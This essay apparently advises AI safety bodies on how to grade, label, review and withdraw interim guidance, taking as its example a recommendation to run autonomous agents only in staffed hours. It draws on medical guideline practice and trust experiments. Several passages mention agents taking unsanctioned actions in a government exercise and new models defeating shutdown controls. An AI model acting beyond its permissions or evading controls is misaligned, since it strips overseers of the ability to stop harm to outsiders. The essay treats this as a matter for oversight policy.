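The examples are all medical, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. Severe AI risks fit the last situation best. That situation allows strong advice against an action on weak evidence that it could be disastrous, if the expected benefit is modest. A safety body could therefore advise strongly against giving an agent unsupervised control of a power station when engineers can do the job nearly as well. The body would still need some evidence of the danger, because imagining a disaster does not count as low-certainty evidence.

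The first situation is harder to apply to AI. Doctors knew that avian influenza killed many of its victims and were unsure only whether the drug helped. With AI, experts often disagree about both the danger and the remedy. The comparison is closer when tests have shown that a model can do serious damage and a safeguard costs little. Even then, a patient weighs a treatment's risks and benefits to themselves, whereas a deployer pays for a safeguard that mostly protects other people. The choice that "almost all informed people" would make therefore depends on which people the panel has in mind.

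The staffed-hours recommendation covers agents that could do far less damage than this, and AISI found no harm from even the worst action in its exercise, so the recommendation should generally be conditional. But some of the work fits the fourth situation. A job that is not urgent and fits into a working day gives the deployer much the same benefit by day as by night, and running it at night may be riskier. A body could strongly recommend staffed hours for those jobs and would have little to regret if night runs turned out to be safe.

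### What readers make of uncertainty

Officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit doubts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

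The pooled results of the four experiments show the same contrast. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell less, by a negligible 0.03 for the range and 0.21 for the sentence. In the experiment that asked about people's views on immigration, those views affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

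Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers did not register any uncertainty. Readers may overlook "interim" in the same way, so an issuer that relies on that one word may keep their trust without conveying that the advice is provisional.

The team also ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on the labour market answered a short survey. Some had read that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They saw the figure as slightly less certain than readers who were given no range did (by 0.19 standard deviations), but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less. These readers already considered the statisticians trustworthy (5.28 out of 7 on average), so the result may not hold for an agency that its readers distrust.

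*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in that number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a general statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the general statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the general statement again reduced trust in the number, by 0.25 standard deviations, but neither the range nor the statement significantly affected trust in the source. The results were similar whether the figures described current deaths or forecast future ones.

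In Kerr and colleagues' studies, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, so an issuer should not expect it to. People can also react in opposite ways that an average does not show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier work in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also cite one experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general.

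For a safety body, the main limitation of these experiments is that they tested uncertainty about a number, whereas a GRADE rating describes the quality of the evidence behind a claim. Van der Bles and colleagues left evidence quality for future research. The experiments also did not measure whether people follow advice. The experiment closest to testing an interim label is one cited by Kerr and colleagues, in which readers were told that an estimate of UK economic output was likely to be revised. This did not affect their trust in the source, but they never saw a revision, so it was an easier test than warning people about advice that later changes.

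### Doubt that exceeds the evidence

A more recent experiment seems at first to support the officials' fears. In 2025 the CDC replaced a statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with text saying that studies had not ruled out a link and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting one. Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested both versions on 2,989 American adults and published the results in *Science* in 2026 as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*. One group read the old text, another read the new text, and a control group read neither.

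According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get recommended vaccinations. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar across political affiliations. Neither CIDRAP nor the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) gives the size of the effects, so they are hard to compare with those that van der Bles and colleagues measured.

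The two sets of results are compatible because a range around an unemployment figure reports uncertainty that the statisticians really have, while the CDC's new text raised doubt about a question that a large body of research had already answered. No number of studies can completely rule out a small effect, so "not ruled out" is true of almost any harm, and it leaves out how much evidence points the other way. The new text also accused health authorities of ignoring research. That accusation would probably reduce trust even without any expression of uncertainty, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

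Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, a co-author at the University of Copenhagen, says that highlighting uncertainty despite broad consensus can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers do not oppose openness about uncertainty, but they want agencies to relate it to everything known on the subject and, where possible, to test new messages before publishing them.

A good label describes the available evidence, its limits and what is missing. An AI safety body could exaggerate doubt about either a risk or a precaution. Saying that nobody has ruled out serious harm from agents running at night would be true but nearly useless, as would a developer's reply that nobody has proved that limiting agents to staffed hours works.

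### Leaving no room in the instruction

Honest uncertainty can also cause trouble if it makes the instruction ambiguous. In November 2020, 910 residents of British Columbia took part in an experiment on pandemic advice. Half read a message assembled from real official statements, in which each piece of advice or information came with a qualification beginning "However", and the rest read nothing. Both groups were equally good at identifying what the authorities expected people to avoid, with about 83% of answers correct. But among people under 40 who had socialised most before the pandemic, those who read the message planned more risky socialising than those who read nothing.

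Younger participants apparently understood the advice but interpreted it as allowing what they already wanted to do. The evidence is limited because the control group read no message, rather than a clear one, and the study found no effect on intentions across the whole sample. The researchers planned to analyse the age groups separately but did not register their prediction about younger people in advance.

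Deployers have a motive to interpret vague advice loosely. An operations manager who wants an agent to finish by morning can decide that an engineer asleep beside a phone counts as staffing, or that a week without alarms proves the controls work. A safety body should therefore confine its doubts to the reasons for its advice and specify the recommended action as precisely as it can. It can define "staffed" precisely even if it is unsure that staffed hours reduce harm.

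### A specimen label

The label below is an illustration, not the NCSC's advice. Its dates, drill standard and expert estimates are invented. The label covers a narrower group of agents than the full staffed-hours recommendation because the evidence is better for agents that people watch.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Run new autonomous agents only in staffed hours until their controls have been shown to work. "Staffed" means that someone on shift is watching the agent live and can stop it. The controls have been shown to work when staff have stopped the agent within five minutes in three surprise drills, one of them at night. |
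| Whom it covers | Deployers whose agents can reach outside networks and who rely on people to watch and interrupt them. It does not cover agents that only make suggestions. |
| Certainty | Low that this shortens the time to shutdown; very low that it prevents harm to outsiders. Experts put the chance that it reduces harm at between 30% and 60%. |
| Strength | Conditional. Most deployers should probably do this, but some have good reasons not to, such as urgent night work or a tested automatic shutdown. |
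| Binding force | None. This is voluntary advice. |
| Reasons | In a government exercise, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. After an alert on a working morning, staff ended every run within the hour. |
| What is unknown | How often agents overstep in ordinary business use, whether people can react in time, and how much useful work the restriction costs. |
| Review date | 15 March 2027 |
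| Expiry date | 14 June 2027, unless the issuer renews it |
| What would change it | Drills that show equally fast shutdown at night, reliable automatic shutdown, or a serious incident at a deployer during unstaffed hours. |

With an assumed issue date of 14 December 2026, the review is due after three months and the advice expires after six, in line with the shelf life WHO gives its emergency guidelines. The last row lists events but not how the issuer would detect them or how quickly it would respond, which are matters of keeping advice current.

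The certainty row includes the experts' range because van der Bles and colleagues found that readers react better to numbers than to general statements of doubt. The range shows disagreement between people and is not a confidence interval, so the label identifies whose estimates they are. Adding the interval calculated from AISI's runs would make the label look more precise than the evidence allows, because that interval describes only one exercise. If a body cannot honestly give a number, it should list what it doesn't know.

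Many readers will not finish a label this long. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CIDRAP that most people do not pay close attention to health guidelines. He was not reporting a measurement, and a company's security staff may read more carefully than the public. But most accounts of the NCSC's post, including those by Mascellino and CIR Magazine, left out even the suggestion about office hours, and they would probably have left out a label at the bottom of the document too.

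The issuer can reduce the loss by putting the most important parts of the label in the recommendation itself: "Interim suggestion, very low certainty, expires 14 June 2027: run new autonomous agents only in staffed hours until their controls have been shown to work." Anyone who copies the sentence also copies its strength, certainty and expiry date. The full label can follow for the few people who need it, such as a lawyer drafting a contract or a reviewer deciding whether to renew the advice.

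The short version may put off a busy manager because "very low certainty" comes before the action. Panels that worry conditional advice will be ignored would expect this. Putting the action first might help, but the qualifications would then be easier to cut. Before publishing, an AI safety body could choose the order by experiment. It could randomly assign different versions to a few hundred deployers and ask them a week later what the advice was, whether they had to follow it and when it would lapse.

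## How to keep advice current and when to withdraw it

A review date is useful only if someone has the evidence and authority to act then. Health agencies have organised such reviews most thoroughly in living guidelines, and the pandemic tested several of these hard.

### How a living guideline works

The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) describes the whole process of keeping guidelines current. Developers first choose which recommendations to update continually, because most don't need it. A recommendation qualifies only if it is a high priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to appear. Advice to vaccinate against polio doesn't qualify because the evidence is already strong, and advice on infection control often doesn't because few new studies are likely.

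The staffed-hours recommendation passes the first two tests. Whether it passes the third depends largely on the issuer. New models appear constantly, but evidence about staffed hours will appear only if someone runs shutdown drills and collects deployers' logs. Otherwise, an AI safety body could search every month and find nothing relevant to its advice.

Once developers have chosen the live recommendations, they repeat their searches at set intervals. The consortium's working standard is to search every three months and review each live recommendation every six. Fast-moving subjects need more frequent searches. Australia's COVID-19 team searched daily at first and later moved its lower-priority topics to weekly searches. The country's stroke guideline team searches monthly but consults its panels only every six months, unless a critical study appears.

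Most new studies don't change the advice, so guideline developers agree in advance on update triggers that will reopen a recommendation. They might wait until new trials have enrolled a certain number of patients, until the certainty of the evidence moves up or down a level, or until an effect is large enough to matter, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. NICE also reopens recommendations when the law changes, when a regulator issues a drug safety warning, or when hospital data show that the disease has changed. Setting thresholds beforehand makes it harder for a panel to admit only the studies it likes. Studies that don't meet the thresholds go into a backlog, and the consortium wants developers to publish the backlog and say when they will address it.

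A standing panel saves the issuer from recruiting experts for every change. Both very large and very small panels can have trouble reaching a quorum, and several rounds of sign-off can delay a recommendation that is otherwise finished. Members must also renew their declarations of interest regularly. That would matter a good deal in AI, where an expert can leave a university for a developer between meetings.

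Each change gets a version number. Version 3.0 might reverse or add a recommendation, while version 3.1 adds a study or clarifies a sentence, and a changelog lists the differences. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of measurements, has such a log. Its entry for 3 March 2026 records the correction of a statistical mistake, and its entry for 8 May records a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The March entry doesn't give the size of the error, which anyone who had relied on the old figures would want to know.

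Developers stop keeping a recommendation live when it no longer meets the three tests or when funding runs out. They should then announce that it has returned to ordinary review, how long it was live, and how they will update it.

### What the pandemic guidelines cost and what they changed

Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce started work on 23 March 2020 and published ten recommendations two weeks later, most of them based on consensus. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) is an insider study of the taskforce's first five months, during which it published 20 weekly updates. By late August it had 66 recommendations, seven guideline panels, more than 200 contributors and the equivalent of 11 full-time staff. The staff had screened 4,091 records and used 189 of them.

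The pace wore people down. In the last round of interviews, staff described colleagues still "working 'til midnight", and many were living under a long lockdown. Some employees had joined on loan for three to six months and left gaps in the team's skills when they departed. Contributors also doubted that every panel needed to meet weekly, and one called the expectation of something new each week "unrealistic". In every survey, at least 85% of respondents were satisfied with the taskforce's work, but the response rate fell from 38% to 16%, and the most exhausted people may have been the least likely to answer. The taskforce later let some panels meet less often but kept publishing weekly.

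Over 40 months the team produced more than 180 recommendations in 120 updates, or about one update every ten days. Looking back, it thought it should have set priorities earlier, worked more closely with other countries, scrutinised doubtful studies sooner and said more about considerations other than the trial evidence. These criticisms concern method, not whether the updates helped patients. One contributor asked in 2020, "Are people actually using them?", but the evaluation by Turner and colleagues was not designed to answer that.

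NICE's guideline on long COVID, first published in December 2020, shows that extensive searching can lead to little change. Staff assessed 11,405 studies in 2021 and 13,181 in 2022. Many of these repeated earlier counts of symptoms, so the team eventually accepted only living reviews and the largest new studies on that subject. NICE carried out one scheduled update, in November 2021, which widened the guideline's scope to include subjects such as vaccination and children. The new evidence did not seriously challenge the existing recommendations. In 2022 NICE replaced scheduled updates with triggers, and no study that year led to an urgent change. The team summarised 184 studies that might matter later.

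The searching was useful because it let NICE honestly tell doctors that the advice was still current. The scheduled update had required a rapid series of panel meetings, whereas under the new system experts received a summary each quarter and filled in an online survey. About 64% responded. After a year without a strong trigger, NICE reduced its monitoring and kept a fast procedure ready in case an important study appeared.

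### How long recommendations last

*Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, compared with about five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines. Some kinds of recommendation lasted much longer than others.

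| Recommendation | Median life in days |
|---|---|
| Drug treatments | 335 |
| Other treatments | 775 |
| Diagnosis | 368 |
| Patients' experience of care | 733 |
| Organisation of services | 739 |
| Any subject, based on quantitative studies | 321 |
| Any subject, based on committee consensus | 739 |

These figures measure how long NICE took to act, which may differ from how long the advice stayed correct. McFarlane and colleagues counted every withdrawal as a major update, and every new analysis too, even if it left the wording unchanged. More than half of the recommendations concerned the organisation of services, and NICE commonly withdrew those. Advice published in the first days of the pandemic and withdrawn after 739 days would have ended around the beginning of April 2022, so the median may partly reflect when NICE withdrew its early guidelines.

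Advice based on consensus lasted longer than advice based on studies, even though consensus is the weaker basis. This is probably because trials kept testing the drug recommendations, while hardly anyone tested the advice on how to run a clinic. The staffed-hours recommendation is also about organising work and would also rest heavily on expert judgement. It could easily stay in place for years because no one had produced the evidence to challenge it, so it needs an expiry date more than a well-studied recommendation would.

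Once NICE decided to update something, it took 29 days on average to publish the change. This excludes the time NICE took to notice that a change was needed.

### WHO's changes on remdesivir and antibody drugs

*Therapeutics for COVID-19*, by Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues, reports that WHO's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs went through 14 versions and covered 15 treatments. The guideline's advice changed most visibly on the antiviral remdesivir and on two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and the combination casirivimab-imdevimab.

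| Date | Remdesivir | Antibody treatments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Conditionally against, for all hospital patients | |
| September 2021 | | Conditionally for casirivimab-imdevimab, in some patients |
| January 2022 | | Conditionally for sotrovimab, in high-risk patients with milder illness |
| March 2022 | | Casirivimab-imdevimab only if a test rules out the Omicron variant |
| April 2022 | Conditionally for, in high-risk patients with milder illness | |
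| September 2022 | Conditionally for, in severe illness; conditionally against, in critical illness | Strongly against both |

In 2020, WHO advised against remdesivir because trials in more than 7,000 hospital patients had not shown that it saved lives. WHO labelled the recommendation conditional, which gave doctors fair notice that it might change. More data later suggested a small benefit for patients who needed oxygen but not a ventilator, so WHO reversed its advice for them. It kept its advice for patients on ventilators and issued new advice for people outside hospital. A headline saying only that WHO had changed its mind would have hidden these differences.

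The antibody trials had been sound, but Omicron's mutations stopped the antibodies from binding well. WHO accepted laboratory evidence of this without waiting for new trials, and its advice on sotrovimab went from a conditional recommendation to a strong warning in eight months. The FDA, which had been tracking each variant's share of infections, withdrew permission to use sotrovimab region by region as a resistant form of Omicron became dominant. It ended the drug's use throughout the United States in April 2022, five months before WHO's warning. A number already measured every week was a better trigger for changing the advice than a general intention to respond to new evidence.

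Advice on AI can become outdated in both ways. More drills could show that the staffed-hours recommendation suits only some agents, much as further trials did for remdesivir. Or a new model could defeat a control that worked well against its predecessors, and the old test results would then be no more help than the early antibody trials.

### Withdrawing advice

A panel that meets to update advice tends to assume that some advice is still needed. It may have no procedure for deciding to withdraw the advice, and its members have little reason to propose ending their own work. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, a practical guide, therefore tells reviewers to write the conditions for ending a living review into the protocol before they begin.

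An issuer may withdraw advice because it was wrong, the danger has passed, better advice has replaced it, or there is no money left to maintain it. The withdrawal notice should tell readers which reason applies, when the advice was withdrawn and what to do next. If the NCSC deleted its post without explanation, one firm might conclude that agents were now safe to run overnight and another that the office-hours suggestion had been a mistake, even though the formal guidance might have replaced the post. The old text should stay online, clearly marked as withdrawn, because contracts may refer to it.

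The FDA had to withdraw advice on a large scale in 2023. It had issued dozens of COVID-19 guidance documents for industry and tied most of them to the federal public health emergency, which was to end on 11 May. In March it decided to let 22 of the 72 documents still in force lapse with the emergency. It extended most of the rest for 180 days, until 7 November, partly to gain time to revise the ones it wanted to keep. Companies had about two months' notice before the first group expired and eight months' before the second. Tying the documents to the emergency was a weakness in the original design. The emergency lasted more than three years and its end depended on a political decision, so for most of that time a company could not tell how long a document would apply or whether the evidence still supported it.

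A fixed expiry date avoids that, but it must come soon enough to matter. WHO set a two-year expiry on its March 2020 brief about how the virus spread, then replaced the brief within four months. An expiry date also means that useful advice may lapse because the responsible official is on leave. How serious a lapse would be depends on the advice. If the staffed-hours recommendation lapsed by accident, some deployers would start running agents at night too soon, which would be bad for any stranger those agents approach. If it stayed in force by accident, careful firms would keep losing work for no good reason, and the other firms would learn to ignore old advice.

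Restrictions that rest on weak evidence, such as limits to staffed hours, should lapse unless the issuer renews them. Basic precautions, such as keeping logs and issuing short-lived credentials, should have a review date but no expiry date. The issuer should warn readers a month before any restriction lapses, which would also catch most accidental lapses.

### How fast advice about AI goes out of date

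METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have reached 27 hours.

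If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. When d is 3.6, it grows about tenfold between annual reviews, 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. It would have roughly doubled between the NCSC's post in August and early December. In the 29 days NICE took on average to publish an update, it would grow by about 20%.

The annual figure is sensitive to the doubling time, which METR has revised more than once. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131, even though the models had not changed.

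| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |

The quarterly figures barely differ, so a body that checks every three months doesn't need to know the exact trend, which is another reason to check often. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that none of the variations it tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though a systematic error in the human timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Even a 10% error in the doubling time would put annual growth anywhere from eightfold to thirteenfold.

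Advice does not become ten times more outdated in a year, because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A longer horizon also does not bring a matching increase in the work firms can hand over to AI. In an earlier note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that some jobs need a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile, and that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

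Progress also looks slower outside the benchmarks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam is a commentator combining measures that different organisations built for different purposes, but a gap that large is unlikely to be all noise.

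For the staffed-hours recommendation, a time horizon should not be read as the number of hours an agent runs, as METR warns on its measurements page. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in a single morning. To find out whether agents are running overnight, a safety body would have to check deployers' logs.

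The horizon also doesn't directly measure most of what the recommendation assumes, such as how often agents overstep or how quickly a night engineer answers the phone. A single release could change an agent's ability to get round a particular control long before the next doubling. The doubling time is therefore best used to set the longest acceptable gap between checks, with triggers to catch sudden changes in between.

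### Update triggers for the staffed-hours recommendation

The specimen label listed three developments that would change the recommendation. To work as a trigger, each one needs a threshold, a way for the issuer to learn that it has been met, and a deadline. The first three rows of the table state those developments more precisely, and the other three rows add new triggers. The numbers are illustrative.

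| Trigger | How the issuer finds out | Deadline for a decision | Probable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent seriously harms an outsider while nobody is on shift | A confidential reporting address; AISI; the press | 5 working days | Firmer advice, or advice covering more agents |
| Staff stop the agent within five minutes in 60 surprise night drills in a row, spread over at least 20 deployers | Monthly returns from volunteers | 20 working days | Allow night running with the same cover |
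| Independent tests show that automatic shutdown works on current agents | AISI or a private evaluator | 20 working days | Exempt deployers that use it |
| In most test runs, an agent completes a harmful action before alerted staff can stop it | AISI or a private evaluator | 10 working days | Replace staffed hours with prior approval or automatic shutdown |
| A quarter of new agents run for longer than a working day | A survey of deployers' logs | Next quarterly check | Clarify how the advice applies to shift work |
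| A law or formal guidance covers the same ground | The issuer's own lawyers | 5 working days | Withdraw, with a pointer to the new text |

The figure is 60 drills because staff who failed 5% of drills would get through 60 in a row only about 4.6% of the time. A run without failures is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%, provided the drills are reasonably independent, which is why they should come from many firms. Volunteers would probably be better prepared than the average deployer, so the issuer should relax the advice only for firms with similar cover.

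The issuer can tighten this advice after one incident but can relax it only after 60 successful drills. Deployers could fairly object that such rules make restrictions easier to add than to remove. The rules are uneven because strangers bear much of the harm if the advice is relaxed too soon. But a single incident may have nothing to do with staffing. The expiry date limits this problem because the issuer has to justify the restriction again every six months, even if nothing has happened.

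The incident trigger also depends on monitoring. The issuer should treat a lack of incident reports as evidence of safety only if it knows that deployers were monitoring their agents at night and would have reported a problem.

Some triggers will be badly chosen, and something important will happen that nobody listed. The panel should therefore be free to reopen the recommendation at any time, if it publishes its reason. It should also publish decisions to leave the recommendation unchanged, because a deployer who hears nothing after a well-known incident cannot tell whether the issuer reviewed the incident and kept its advice or has not yet reviewed it.

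### The costs of frequent change

Maintaining a single recommendation would take far fewer people than Australia's taskforce had. Two part-time analysts and a panel of eight could probably do it, with a quarterly survey of the kind NICE used. But an AI safety body may have dozens of recommendations, and the same few experts would be needed for all of them, and also for incidents and tests of new models. The taskforce's experience suggests keeping only a few recommendations live, employing staff for longer than six months, and cancelling any meeting that has nothing to decide.

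Frequent updates are also hard for readers to keep up with. A hospital doctor following every Australian update would have had to read a new version every ten days for more than three years. Version numbers help only if they distinguish important changes from minor ones. An issuer could send an alert when a recommended action changes, and save corrected links and newly added studies for the quarterly check. Minor changes are likely to be common. In NICE's guidelines, the median time to a minor change was 100 days, often after a reader had pointed out something unclear.

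The largest cost may fall on firms that have to rebuild their controls. Suppose each revision costs deployers K to adopt, and the monthly harm from outdated advice grows by h for every month since the last revision. If the issuer revises every t months, the average monthly cost is

K/t + ht/2

which is lowest when

t = √(2K/h)

With invented values of 18 for K and 1 for h, the best interval is six months. If advice goes out of date twice as fast, h becomes 2 and the best interval falls to about 4.2 months, rather than halving to three. Faster progress in AI is a reason to revise more often, but less than proportionately, because every revision still takes the same effort to adopt. The formula assumes that advice goes out of date at a steady rate, so it doesn't cover a new attack that suddenly makes a control useless, when the issuer should act at once.

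Checking advice takes up the time of a few of the issuer's staff, while changing it makes work for every deployer. An AI safety body could therefore check the staffed-hours recommendation every quarter, group ordinary changes into two dates a year and reserve immediate changes for emergencies. If it tightens the advice in an emergency, firms should first adopt the safest simple measure, such as switching agents off at night, and then have a few months to build anything more elaborate. Firms can take as long as they like to respond when the advice is relaxed.

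Recommendations can save firms some of this work by specifying a result instead of a tool. If staff must be able to stop an agent within five minutes, a firm can keep its existing system as long as drills show that they can. A firm told to use a particular monitoring tool may have to replace it whenever the issuer decides another is better.

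## What revised advice costs in trust

Deployers who have just rebuilt their controls may trust an AI safety body less if it asks them to do it again. If every revision reduces trust, the body has a reason to delay corrections, or to stay silent until it is sure. Most experiments on changed advice have found a small loss of trust. But none of them compares correcting a mistake with defending it, which is the choice an issuer faces after making one.

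### Trust and compliance

Trusting an adviser can mean believing that its advice is likely to be right (competence) or that it gives its real reasons and admits what it doesn't know (honesty). *Restoring Trust in Public Institutions* (Briscese and Grignani, 2024) makes a similar distinction between competence and integrity. A reversal counts against an adviser's competence unless circumstances changed, but it counts against its honesty only if the adviser knew better at the start or hid its motives.

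Complying with advice is different from agreeing with it or trusting its source. A bank that thinks the advice is foolish may still run its agents only during staffed hours because its insurer requires it. Another firm may trust the NCSC completely and still run an urgent job overnight.

People can agree with advice less but intend to follow it more. Albornoz, Bottan and colleagues (2022), in *Backlash Against Expert Recommendations*, showed COVID-19 recommendations to about 26,000 people in 12 Latin American countries and attributed some of the recommendations to experts. The attribution reduced agreement with the advice to avoid social gatherings by 4.4 percentage points. It also reduced agreement with the advice to wear a mask but increased people's intention to wear one. An AI safety body that counts only how many firms follow its advice could therefore miss a fall in trust.

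### What surveys can establish

In April 2021, the columnist Ramesh Ponnuru argued that American health officials had led the public to distrust them by reversing their advice on masks and by lacking candour (Ponnuru, 2021). He cited polling by the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), in which trust in the CDC fell by 16 points between the spring and autumn of 2020. He accepted that President Trump and other Republicans had done a lot to cause the fall.

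The timing fits his argument poorly. KFF apparently took its spring reading in mid-April, after the CDC had changed its mask advice, so the starting figure would already have included any immediate loss of trust. The decline also has other explanations. *Trust in the U.S. Government and Its Health Agencies* describes how political leaders disrupted the agencies' work with misleading and sometimes false information. Briscese and Grignani surveyed Americans seven times between April and October 2020. They found that the decline in trust was more closely related to partisan media and mistaken beliefs about the severity of the crisis than to bad personal experiences.

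*A Failure to Communicate*, an article on American pandemic messaging, takes a more hopeful view than Ponnuru. It suggests that the public can often forgive officials' mistakes and that credibility depends heavily on honesty and openness.

The best survey evidence comes from the US National Cancer Institute's 2022 Health Information National Trends Survey. It asked 5,842 adults how often experts' health recommendations seemed to change, how often they seemed to conflict, and how much they trusted various sources for information about cancer. Of those who thought recommendations often changed, 68% had at least some trust in government health agencies, compared with 76% of those who thought recommendations rarely or never changed. The gap was much wider for conflict, with 61% of those who thought recommendations often conflicted having at least some trust, compared with 82% of those who thought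 they rarely or never did.

Many people probably noticed both conflicting and changing advice. In an analysis that included both answers, age, education and other characteristics, people who rarely noticed conflict had 2.9 times the odds of trusting the agencies. Noticing change made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.46). Experts who contradict one another may therefore reduce trust more than experts who change their minds, although people may not remember which they saw.

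The survey cannot show that revisions caused distrust. People answered it only once, so some may have distrusted the agencies first and then noticed changes more readily. Partisan news could have encouraged both the distrust and the impression of constant change. The survey also didn't record which revisions people had in mind or whether they were justified. About 95% of people trusted doctors, whether or not they thought recommendations often changed, even though doctors pass on many of the same recommendations.

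### Experiments on changed advice

Experiments can test whether reminding people of a change in guidance lowers their trust, because the researchers decide who gets the reminder. Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey (2021), in *When guidance changes*, recruited about 1,900 Americans in early April 2020 and showed them all the CDC's latest projection of COVID-19 deaths. A randomly chosen group also read reminders that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. People in this group were less likely to revise their own estimates of the death toll after seeing the projection and reported less trust in the government.

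Rafkin and colleagues explain this with a model of signal extraction, in which people treat an official statement as an imperfect signal of the truth. In the textbook version of such a model, someone who starts with an estimate m and hears an official figure s moves to

m + k(s − m)

where k = V / (V + N). V measures how unsure people are of their own estimate, and N measures how much error they expect in official statements. (Both are variances.) Suppose someone expects 40,000 deaths and hears a projection of 120,000. If V and N are equal, k is 0.5 and the new estimate is 80,000. If an earlier official blunder has tripled N, k is only 0.25 and the new estimate is 60,000.

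On this view, listeners can reasonably discount an adviser's new position after the old one has failed. The same reasoning suggests that dishonesty should do more lasting harm than error. Honest mistakes can fall on either side of the truth, so a listener who averages many statements will get closer to it. An adviser with a hidden goal tends to err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that error.

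The experiment provides little evidence about how revised advice from an agency affects trust. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) point out in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* that one group read Trump's dismissals of the virus while the comparison group read neutral statements. Everyone then read statements in which he acknowledged the risk. Participants may have lost trust because Trump changed his position, or because his original position looked wrong to them. It is also unclear whether they would have reacted the same way to anyone else.

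Gretton and colleagues avoided these problems by describing health officials and scientists in closely matched passages. In October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read about masks, distancing, asymptomatic spread and spread by children. On masks, one group read that officials had recommended them months earlier and still did. The other read that officials had advised against them months earlier but now recommended them. Both versions were defensible because officials had said both things by then.

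People who read about changing advice rated public health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read about steady advice. They also rated the authorities' trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their intention to get vaccinated was unaffected, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already meant to. Canadians who read about changing advice were less willing to download a contact-tracing app, averaging 2.41 rather than 3.16 on a five-point scale, but Americans were not. Because there was no group that read nothing, changing advice may have harmed the authorities' reputation, steady advice may have improved it, or both.

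Lyons, Merola and Reifler, in *Shifting medical guidelines*, tested the reversal of much older advice. Doctors have long told patients to finish a course of antibiotics, but some researchers argued in 2017 that this lacked good evidence. In November 2018, half of 1,263 people in the UK read a message with the usual advice, and the other half read one telling them to stop when they felt better.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read the new advice scored 16 points higher on belief in stopping early than those who read the usual advice, and 19 points higher on intention to do so. The credibility of doctors and medical researchers did not change, but people's general intention to follow medical researchers' guidelines on other issues was 6 points lower, or about a third of a point on the original seven-point scale.

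This study tested trust in the experts under favourable conditions. The new advice was less demanding for patients, and 53% of participants already thought that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary increased resistance. The message also did not name an organisation, so participants did not see any particular body admit a mistake.

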